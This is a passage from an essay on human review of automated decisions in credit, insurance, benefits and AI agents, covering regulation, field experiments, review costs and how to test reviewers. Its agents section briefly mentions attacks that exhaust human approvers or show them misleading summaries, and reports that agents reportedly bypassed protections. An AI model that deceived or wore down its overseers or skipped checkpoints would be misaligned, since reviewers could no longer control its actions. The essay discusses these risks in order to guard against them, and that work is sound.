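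In its next circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons did not accurately or specifically describe the real ones. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

Neither circular appears to be in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The 2023 circular was almost certainly withdrawn the same day, because *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a summary by the law firm WBK, counts multiple items on refusals by AI or complex credit models among the 67 documents withdrawn. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the bureau's acting director wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during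 its review.

The withdrawal leaves the legal duty in place, because the circulars only interpreted a duty that Congress created and the bureau cannot repeal. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons and make no exception for complicated models. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) points out that state enforcement and private lawsuits continue, and suggests that companies document how their policies follow the law itself. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The point about checklists also long predates the CFPB. In 1983, the appeals court in *Fischl v. GMAC*, the case about "insufficient" credit references, criticised the finance company for relying mechanically on a sample list.

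Applicants no longer have a federal regulator publicly committed to this reading. A borrower who is refused credit and gets a vague letter may now have to find a lawyer or a state official willing to take up the case.

### The European right to a human review

American credit applicants have no right to make a lender reconsider its decision, even when it gives them complete and accurate reasons. The EU's new consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, gives borrowers that right. It covers credit of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers that earlier rules left out, but not mortgages.

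Article 18 of the directive applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her if it used automated processing and that she can have a person assess her application. These rights are wider than the one summarised in Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025), which describes a right to human intervention after an automated rejection.

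The GDPR leaves a gap when a loan officer plays a meaningful part in each refusal. The directive closes it by using the word "involves", so the bank owes an explanation if software assessed the applicant, even if a person made the final decision. With the directive in place, Article 86 of the AI Act may add little for ordinary consumer loans, but mortgage applicants will need it more.

Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reports that the rules have applied since 20 November 2026, mainly to contracts made from that date. But a directive normally binds private lenders only through national law, and many countries are late in passing the necessary laws, which were due by 20 November 2025. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists the 23.

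By 1 October seven of those had dropped off the list, including Germany, Belgium and Sweden. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026) reports that the Commission gave the other 16, including France, Spain, the Netherlands, Poland and Ireland, two months to finish. That period has just ended, so the Commission can now ask the Court of Justice to fine any that still haven't finished.

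The list does not fully show where the directive is in effect. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* records that France fully transposed it in September 2025, yet the Commission still named France 13 months later, perhaps because it considers the French laws incomplete. Italy was on neither list, but its decree allows an adaptation period that may depend on further rules from the Bank of Italy. Austria's Consumer Credit Act 2026 puts the directive into effect, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement from the Austrian retail association Handelsverband. An Austrian shopper who is refused credit can therefore rely on a national law, while someone refused by the same company's software in a country without one may have only the GDPR, the *SCHUFA* ruling and the explanation that the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling guarantees.

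Fraud checks may fall outside these protections. The directive's right applies to creditworthiness assessments, and the AI Act's credit entry excludes fraud detection. If a bank rejects an applicant because software suspects a false identity, she may get neither the explanation nor the review, although the refusal harms her just as much. She would have to argue that the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions applies.

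### Insurance customers get less

American insurance customers have a weaker right to know the reasons for their premiums. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that charges someone more because of her credit report must tell her and name the agency that supplied it. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this duty covers a new customer's first premium, but only if the premium is higher than it would have been had the insurer ignored the report. Under that baseline, a customer with a middling score can pay much more than one with an excellent score and never receive a notice.

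In August 2025, the European insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI uses that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as car insurance or claims handling. EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain outcomes in terms that suit the recipient, and to provide human oversight in proportion to the risk. If a model is hard to explain, the insurer can compensate with other controls, such as limits on what the system may do. The opinion gives customers no new rights, and they depend on their national supervisor to press insurers to follow it.

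### Checking the model instead of the case

Banks also oversee the model itself, through a long-established practice called model risk management. A bank keeps an inventory of its models that records each one's purpose, owner and known weaknesses. Before the bank uses a model, people who did not build it validate it by examining its data and design and testing it on cases that were not used to develop it. They need enough expertise and standing to challenge the developers and to have a model changed or rejected. Once the model is in use, staff monitor it, mainly by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones.

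In its 2011 guidance, for years the standard text on the subject, the Federal Reserve also told banks to analyse overrides. If staff overrode a model often, or if their overrides consistently improved its results, the model probably needed rebuilding. Analysing overrides together makes much better use of loan officers' judgement than treating each one as a separate event. An officer who approves a self-employed applicant against the score helps only that applicant, but if the bank notices that its officers have done so 50 times and that most of the borrowers repaid, it can correct the model for every self-employed applicant.

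Model risk management is the current practice closest to the institutional oversight that Green proposes for governments, but it primarily protects the bank. The bank cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, so a model that wrongly refuses a whole group can still look excellent when the bank compares predicted and actual defaults. Giving individual applicants reasons and reviews is one of the few ways to discover such an error.

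American regulators have loosened this discipline. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 text with new guidance. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC, one of the agencies, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will criticise a bank only if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

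The new guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models, including credit scores, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The guidance therefore does not cover a language model that summarises loan files for an officer. The agencies intend to ask for public comment on such systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. For now, the law requires an American bank to explain a refusal, but the bank has only flexible advice on checking the model that produced it.

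### What other supervisors expect

Under the AI Act, a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance is presumed to meet most of the requirements for a quality management system, as well as a deployer's duty to monitor the AI system. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported that it had found no significant contradictions between the Act and EU banking and payments law.

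This does not extend to human oversight. A bank that builds its own scoring model still has the oversight duties of both provider and deployer. A validation team that examines the model once a year can't replace reviewers, because it does not see individual applicants.

Supervisors elsewhere are working out how much explanation to demand. A September 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, examines the mismatch between complex AI and rules written for simpler models. It warns that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, but suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks manage the risks. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its importance,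 and set controls such as explainability and human oversight accordingly.

The Institute's proposal is reasonable for a model that helps a bank forecast its cash needs, since the bank bears the losses from a mistake. It is much less attractive for a model that refuses people loans, because the bank would benefit from the better performance while the applicant would lose the explanation.

### What happens when lenders adjust the model

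Lending has field experiments with real money, which benefits administration mostly lacks. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports one of the largest. The researchers worked with a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell to them on credit. A neural network recommended a credit line for each customer. The experiment covered 428 suppliers with almost 500,000 customers in total, and a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider to raise or lower the recommendation.

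Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers. But discretion led to a detectable improvement in credit risk only for very obscure firms, private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. This fits the findings from Allegheny County, where call screeners helped most when they had information that the model lacked.

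Where suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider increased credit risk, although their later sales rose. The formula for errors after review would count these adjustments as wrongful overrides, but the suppliers may have knowingly taken the risk to win business. An override rate therefore can't show whether lenders are correcting the model or pursuing a different aim, so a bank has to know what its officers are paid for before it can interpret the rate. The experiment also involved trade credit between companies that often know each other, whereas a consumer who applies online has no such relationship with her lender.

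*Second Opinions* studies consumer loans using data from the American online lender LendingClub. The company randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which allowed a person to review the algorithm's decision. Among borrowers with identical visible credit profiles, those who went through verification paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted, so the reviewers seem to have found real risks.

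This is successful oversight for the lender, but human review can cost the borrower money because the reviewer looks for reasons to charge her more as well as less. A right to human intervention is safer for her if she decides whether to use it, as in the European directive.

In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an accurate algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw this explanation did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree. They did best when the recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors shown, such as a recommended refusal alongside signs of a reliable borrower. Their corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky loans, and the evaluators and algorithm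 together outperformed either alone.

Few of the laboratory experiments on explanations had such a good result. One likely reason is that the evaluators could simply check whether the stated factors fitted the case. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse, so a bank could not copy the result by urging its staff to be sceptical. He says the gains came from a small set of cases, and without the catch rate and wrongful-override rate it is hard to say how much another lender would benefit.

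Some studies have to estimate what following the AI would have achieved. *The Value of Man in AI and Man*, on small-business lending, compares the profit from loan officers' decisions with an estimate of the profit from following the AI. The estimate assumes that a borrower is equally likely to default under either decision. But a larger loan is harder to repay, so if the AI recommended a smaller one, the estimate leaves out the lower risk of default. At a seminar on the paper, a discussant singled out the problem that nobody observed what would have happened under the AI's advice.

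Human review does better in these studies than in the European Commission's lending experiment, in which professionals mostly ignored good advice. The reviewers were doing their own jobs, on cases with consequences, and often had information the model lacked. None of the studies shows that a loan officer who sees only the score and the application form would improve on the model.

### What does a readable model cost?

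Measurements on standard credit data only modestly support the usual defence of opaque credit models, which is that readable models are less accurate. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit lines and invited researchers to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University instead submitted a model that people could read, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

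That is one small dataset with a couple of dozen tidy features. Complex models have more to gain from messier data, such as thousands of bank transactions. In *Machine + Man*, Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers could not improve on the neural network for private firms with social media accounts because it drew on unusual data. A better model may also help applicants by identifying reliable borrowers whom a simple scorecard would refuse for lack of a credit history.

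A bank can estimate how much more it would lose to defaults by using a readable model instead of a black box. Suppose it makes 10,000 loans, 4.0% of borrowers default under the black box and 4.2% under the readable model, and each default costs the bank €3,000. The readable model leads to 20 more defaults, which cost €60,000, or €6 per loan. The bank would recover at least part of that by spending less on building, testing and defending explanations. A gap of a full percentage point would be a serious argument for the black box, because the readable model would then cost the bank €30 per loan and leave 100 more people with debts they couldn't repay.

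Testing the two models on their own also leaves out the loan officer. Lu's evaluators made better corrections when they could see the algorithm's reasons, so a readable model that is slightly worse alone might lead to better decisions once a person reviews its output. The 2021 experiments on simple models suggest it might also lead to worse ones, so the bank should compare the two models with its own officers reviewing the output.

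## Fitting review to volume, cost and speed

Reviewing live decisions all year costs a bank much more than having its loan officers test two models on a few hundred old applications. Suppose a benefits office decides 200,000 claims a year and a proper review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing every claim would take 40,000 hours, or 25 caseworkers each working about 1,600 hours a year. At €30 an hour, they would cost €1.2 million, or €6 a claim. Reviewing only 15% of claims would take 3.75 caseworkers and cost €180,000.

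The result depends heavily on the assumed review time of 12 minutes per claim. At the reported speed of Cigna's refusals, one person could sign off the year's claims in 67 hours. If the office hires 20 reviewers instead of 25 and still reviews every claim, it will have 40,000 claims waiting after a year, and a new claimant will wait three months.

### Which errors are in the other 85%?

Suppose the model gets 5% of claims wrong, or 10,000 a year, and the reviewers perform like the caseworker in the earlier example, who corrected 40% of wrong outputs and made 3% of right ones wrong. Suppose also that claims can be ranked by the model's confidence, and that the 15% with the lowest confidence contain errors at three times the average rate.

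| Claims reviewed | Reviewers | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left in all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| All | 25 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 5,700 | 11,700 |
| Random 15% | 3.75 | 1,500 | 600 | 855 | 10,255 |
| Most doubtful 15% | 3.75 | 4,500 | 1,800 | 765 | 8,965 |

Reviewing everything is the most expensive option and leaves the most errors. Reviewing only the doubtful claims removes 1,035 errors at about €174 each, because those claims are wrong often enough that this reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. She may do worse on them than on ordinary claims, since claims that are hard for the model may also be hard for her. But her catch rate on them would have to fall from 40% to 17% before the benefit disappeared.

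Even so, 5,500 of the 10,000 errors are in claims that nobody reviews. This is typical of real systems. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested software that judges whether a text is favourable to a person or organisation it mentions. In one collection of texts, the least confident 10% of outputs had 3.2 times the average error rate, which left 68% of the errors in the other 90%. In a second collection, the least confident 10% had 4.4 times the average rate, which left 56%.

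*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a similar result in a clinical setting. A checking layer sent 27.7% of cases to review. Accuracy was 84.4% among the remaining cases, compared with 71.5% across all cases, but the remaining cases still contained about 564 of the system's 1,425 errors. If reviewers corrected 70% of the errors they received, a rate the paper uses only as an illustration, about 58% of all errors would remain.

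### Choosing what to review

Selecting cases for human review by the model's own uncertainty misses the errors it makes with high confidence. A fraud model trained on few seasonal workers may flag a fruit picker's irregular income as suspicious with high confidence. A faulty rule, such as Robodebt's income averaging, may produce no uncertainty score.

Another approach is to review the cases where a mistake would do most damage. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simple rule for this. Let q be the probability that an output is right, L the loss if it is wrong, k the cost of a review and r the chance that the result is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the output has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, while reviewing it costs k + rL. Review is cheaper when:

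q < 1 − r − k/L

If a review costs €6 and leaves 4% of results wrong, and an error costs €100, the office should review any output with less than a 90% chance of being right. If an error costs €1,000, the threshold rises to 95.4%. It stays below 96% however much an error costs, because a reviewer who is wrong 4% of the time can't improve on a system that is wrong less often.

The rule needs accurate inputs. Many models' confidence scores don't match their accuracy, and r is probably higher for difficult cases. The office also has to decide whose loss L measures. A wrongly stopped payment may cost the office nothing if the claimant never appeals, even though she falls behind on her rent. A rule based on stakes also leaves small errors uncorrected, however many there are.

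An office could instead review only adverse outcomes. If it refuses a fifth of its 200,000 claims, checking every refusal takes five reviewers. This protects the people with most to lose from a mistake, but it misses wrong approvals and awards that are too low, since the system records those as successes. Reviewers who see only refusals may also become worse at recognising a valid claim.

Random samples find few errors for the effort, but they include claims the model scored with high confidence. In the example, 2,000 random claims from the unreviewed 85% would contain about 65 errors, enough to show whether one kind of claimant is overrepresented among them. I expect most offices would do best if reviewers spent most of their time on doubtful and high-stakes claims and the rest on a random sample.

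Researchers have also trained algorithms to decide when a case should go to a person, a method called learning to defer. An uncertainty threshold uses only the model's uncertainty, whereas these algorithms also estimate how well the reviewer would do. They could leave a claim that is hard for both the model and the caseworker with the model, if the caseworker usually does worse on such claims. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes two difficulties. The system gets feedback only on cases that somebody reviewed, so it learns little about its confident errors. Reviewers also have limited capacity, so sending them one more case is harder to justify when the queue is long.

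Reviewers also get tired. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), most of this research assumes that an expert's performance stays constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead tracks how much work the person has already done and sets upper and lower limits on the workload.

Handing a case to a reviewer can itself change the reviewer's decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions where the AI was wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong predictions cut this to 50%. Showing another group the message "the model defers to you" instead of the wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy.

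But significantly more conditions that needed treatment went untreated when clinicians saw that message than when clinicians worked without AI. Those who saw it may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The experiment also favoured deferral, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

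### Does review pay for itself?

Critics of broad review duties argue that checking uses up the savings that justified automation. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions forecasts that its own algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Delay matters too, because a correct payment that arrives three months late can still leave someone in debt.

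Defenders of review reply that errors also cost money, though someone else often pays. Wrong decisions lead to appeals, repayments and compensation, as the Australian government found after Robodebt. They may also reduce public trust. In a British government survey, 91% of adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human input, although a survey of concerns can't show how much trust people lose after an actual mistake.

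When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a deployer would spend roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight, depending on the use. At €30 an hour, €8,000 pays for about 1,300 reviews of 12 minutes each, or less than 1% of the claims in the example. That amount might be enough for a small firm that makes a few hundred decisions a year, but it is far too low for a large benefits office that reviews even 15% of its claims.

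In Britain, the impact assessment for the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111, or about £4.9 million in total for the 44,000 businesses that the ICO thinks use automated decisions. The assessment also includes a government estimate of £4.7 million a year in savings on legal advice among the guidance's benefits. A footnote attributes those savings to the legislation rather than the guidance, so they are weak evidence that the guidance will pay for itself. The summary of costs mentions fairness testing, record keeping and handling people's requests but gives no figures for them.

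An office can do better with its own figures. In the example, selective review is worthwhile if an average error costs the office and the claimant more than €174 between them, which seems likely once an appeal is involved. Reviewing everything there isn't worthwhile however much an error costs, because it adds errors. Selective review has also saved work in practice, most clearly in the MASAI breast-screening trial. The office should still be wary of savings measured only in speed. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for staff to accept the system's output.

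### Decisions too fast for review

Securities trading algorithms send orders within fractions of a second, so nobody can review a decision before it takes effect. Regulators therefore require people to set limits in advance. A 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading requires firms to automatically block orders outside set price ranges or above a maximum value or volume. Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and staff who monitor trading as it happens. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to use similar limits.

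The collapse of Knight Capital shows why giving a person the power to switch a system off is not enough. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused the American broker's system to send more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders while staff were still looking for the cause.

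A benefits office could borrow this idea by automatically suspending its model if the model flags twice as many claims as usual in a day. This would catch a sudden fault but not a steady bias against one group, which never crosses the limit. Trading firms have a strong reason to set tight limits because they lose their own money when their systems fail. But a benefits office that wrongly stops payments may appear to be saving money, so someone other than the manager responsible for savings should set the limit.

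### AI agents that work through many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and decides along the way what to do next. In a benefits office, an agent might read a claimant's emails, look up her employer, update her record, calculate the award and draft the letter. A reviewer can approve each step, approve only certain steps, or check the work afterwards.

In theory, approving each step gives a reviewer the most control. But if a claim takes 30 steps and each approval takes 30 seconds, she spends 15 minutes on it, longer than a full review of the finished claim. She is also unlikely to keep paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop looking closely at what they approve. To judge a step properly, they would have to keep in mind the agent's plan, its earlier actions and its current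 state, and today's screens give them little help with this.

Attackers could exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. These users seem to have moved from approving steps to watching for problems, though it is unclear from the figures whether they catch more of them.

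Checkpoints use less of the reviewer's attention. The office could require approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as stopping a payment or sending a letter. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of how people use the OpenClaw agent, describes one user who kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human". Other users complained about requests that covered steps they had already authorised or appeared where they couldn't answer them.

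The agent must not be able to skip a checkpoint. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software around the agent that enforces fixed checkpoints and can trigger a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. For a benefits office, the simplest safeguard is to give the agent an account that can't release or stop payments. But a reviewer at a checkpoint can still approve a neat letter based on a payslip the agent misread 20 steps earlier.

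The quality of the review also limits what checkpoints can achieve. In *READY or Not* (2026), which tested office agents, the range of reliability the system could reach depended on how successful human review was assumed to be, rather than on the agent's ability. When review was assumed to be more successful, the system accepted more of the agent's work without review, and that work was less reliable.

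Checking afterwards is cheaper still, but people find it hard. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of every step. Participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts when asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant believed a log that didn't match the shopping basket.

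A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked "reasonable". These studies were small and covered everyday tasks. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to spot. A log for a caseworker should at least show which documents the agent looked for and failed to find, since these gaps can be missed in a list of completed steps.

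### What regulators said about agents in 2026

British regulators have so far applied existing law to agents. In January, the ICO published a report on agents, which it described as early thinking rather than guidance. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* explains that organisations remain fully responsible for how agents use personal information. The ICO also doubted that end users could always manage the risks, so suppliers may have to build in controls before selling an agent. In March, the ICO and the regulators for competition, finance and communications agreed that British rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply to agents. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents.

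The ICO then opened a call for evidence on 8 October. The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the regulator will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO was also asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections. Its director of technology regulation said the fact that "AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

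*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts the call's 30 requests for evidence by theme. Eight concern transparency, including summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used. Others concern tamper-evident logs and how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages.

Which stage counts as the decision matters most for a benefits office. If an agent marks a claimant as uncooperative at step 12 and a caseworker approves the refusal at step 30, the office will say that a person decided. The claimant could reply, by analogy with *SCHUFA*, that the agent made the real decision at step 12. The caseworker's approval is much easier to defend if she can see that step in the log and has the time and authority to reverse it.

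## Testing whether the oversight works

A caseworker can have the time and authority to reverse an agent's step and still never do it, so an office has to measure whether her review prevents harm. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs she departs from. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could mean that the officers had stopped thinking for themselves, or that the recommendations were usually right.

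### Why the override rate proves little

A reviewer's overrides include both the errors she corrects and the correct outputs she wrongly changes. In the earlier formula's terms, the override rate is ec + (1 − e)w. All three hypothetical reviewers below override about 5% of outputs.

| Reviewer | System's error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful-override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
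| Perfect | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Careless | 5% | 40% | 3.2% | 6% |
| Inattentive | 25% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

As with the Polish job-seeker profiles, the override rate is more informative once the office knows how often the system is wrong, because the two figures together set an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers caught. For example, if VioGén's recommendations were wrong in 20% of cases, the officers corrected at most a quarter of the errors. At the extreme, someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing it, a point *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes about software checks.

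A high override rate is no more reassuring, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates.

### A trial before launch

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of checking oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has been trained. This takes few resources, but it doesn't establish that the reviewer notices errors. Watching reviewers at work and counting the errors they catch takes more resources and requires people who know how to run experiments. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, and warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

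A benefits office can run a small experiment on closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows, perhaps because specialists have re-examined them. It randomly assigns each claim to a caseworker working alone or to one who sees the system's output, and records what the system would have decided by itself. The participants should be the staff who will do the job, using the real screen and given the usual time per case.

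If the system is wrong on 5% of claims, 400 random files contain only about 20 errors, too few to learn much from. The office can instead choose 100 files that the system got wrong and 300 that it got right. Suppose each arrangement covers all 400 files, with different caseworkers, and produces these mistakes:

| Who decides | Mistakes on the 100 files the system got wrong | Mistakes on the 300 it got right | Error rate in the trial | Error rate expected in live use |
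|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 40 | 30 | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| System alone | 100 | 0 | 25% | 5% |
| Both together | 45 | 9 | 13.5% | 5.1% |

The combination looks best in the trial only because the office included far more system errors than would occur in live work. The last column corrects for this by weighting the files the system gets wrong at 5% and those it gets right at 95%, as in live work. With these weights, the caseworker adds nothing to the system's accuracy, though the system is much more accurate than the caseworker. If the law doesn't let the system decide alone, the office should go ahead with the combination, because its error rate is 5.1%, compared with 11.5% for the caseworker alone.

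Caseworkers also made five more mistakes on the first set of files when they saw the system's wrong output. The gap is a rough measure of automation bias, but it is so small that it could be due to chance.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors in live work than in the trial. Errors made up a quarter of the trial files but are rare in ordinary work, and people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. An office therefore also needs to test its reviewers during ordinary work.

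### Planting errors in live work

In its guide, the Spanish regulator AESIA would let a provider switch on the "forced error" mode only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real mistake. In the guide's example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to spot the problem and enter the right range.

AESIA's objection is a good one if the office alters the output for a real claimant. It is much weaker if the office plants whole fictional claims, since no claimant is waiting for the result. A bank can likewise reuse an old application under an invented name, and a hospital can add an old scan with a known tumour to the reading list. Some safeguards are still necessary:

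- The payment system rejects any instruction about a fictional claimant, so a reviewer's mistake cannot trigger a payment or a letter.
- Someone outside the team holds the list of planted claims and checks every day that none has gone further.
- The screen reveals the planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided.
- Staff know that the office plants errors, but not when, and the results do not affect anyone's pay.
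- The office stops planting claims when real claimants are waiting too long.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own tests of AI-written drafts. An office can reduce the problem by planting copies of real mistakes its system has made, including some made with high confidence.

An office that updates its model or changes a threshold should measure again how often its reviewers catch errors. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who checked the matches of four commercial face recognition systems. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to detect. The rate at which reviewers accepted false matches also varied nearly twofold between systems.

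### How many planted errors are enough?

Planners often assume what share of errors reviewers will catch because they have not measured it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. Reviewing the AI's flags would bring 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors if reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, and 21 if they corrected all of them.

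To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an office needs about this many planted errors:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a catch rate near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the test needs 81 planted errors (3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01). If 2% of the cases in the queue are planted, reviewers have to check 4,050 cases to see all 81.

| What the office wants to know | Planted errors | Cases if 2% are planted |
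|---|---|---|
| The team's catch rate, within 10 points | 81 | 4,050 |
| The same for each of two groups of claimants | 162 | 8,100 |
| The team's catch rate, within 5 points | 323 | 16,150 |
| Each of four caseworkers' catch rates, within 10 points | 324 | 16,200 |

The office in the earlier example, which reviews 30,000 claims a year, would finish the first test in about seven weeks. Reviewing the 81 planted claims at 12 minutes each would take caseworkers 16 hours and cost less than €500. Judging each caseworker separately would take more than six months, so the test suits teams better than individuals. The formula assumes that the results are independent, so the office needs a larger sample if one caseworker misses far more errors than the others or if many of the planted errors are alike.

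The wrongful-override rate should be measured at least as carefully as the catch rate. With a catch rate of 70% and a wrongful-override rate of 3%, review breaks even when the system is wrong on 4.1% of claims. If the true catch rate is 60% or 80%, the break-even point moves to 4.8% or 3.6%. If the true wrongful-override rate is 2% or 4%, it moves to 2.8% or 5.4%. A one-point error in the wrongful-override rate therefore shifts the break-even point more than a ten-point error in the catch rate. To measure wrongful overrides, the office can have a specialist re-examine every override without knowing which answer came from the system.

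An office may want to stop reviewing some kinds of claim altogether. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how many outputs the office should first audit without finding an error. The number is three divided by the highest error rate the office would accept, so a limit of 0.5% requires 600 error-free audits.

### Time, appeals and groups

A drop in review time per case is a useful warning sign. If caseworkers took 12 minutes per case in the trial and take 90 seconds six months later, they have probably stopped opening the files. Long review times are less informative, since a caseworker can spend 20 minutes on a case and still accept a wrong answer. The office should also compare review time with the time available before the decision takes effect.

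*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the reviewer accepted the output, to look for rubber-stamping. Most offices examine only overrides, where the reviewer evidently did look at the output.

Appeal outcomes reveal errors that testers did not plant, but a low number of appeals may mean only that people don't know the procedure or fear the consequences of complaining. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore recommends testing whether people can find and use the procedure, and tracking how long appeals take, how many succeed and whether the same fault recurs. An auditor should check that someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders each case.

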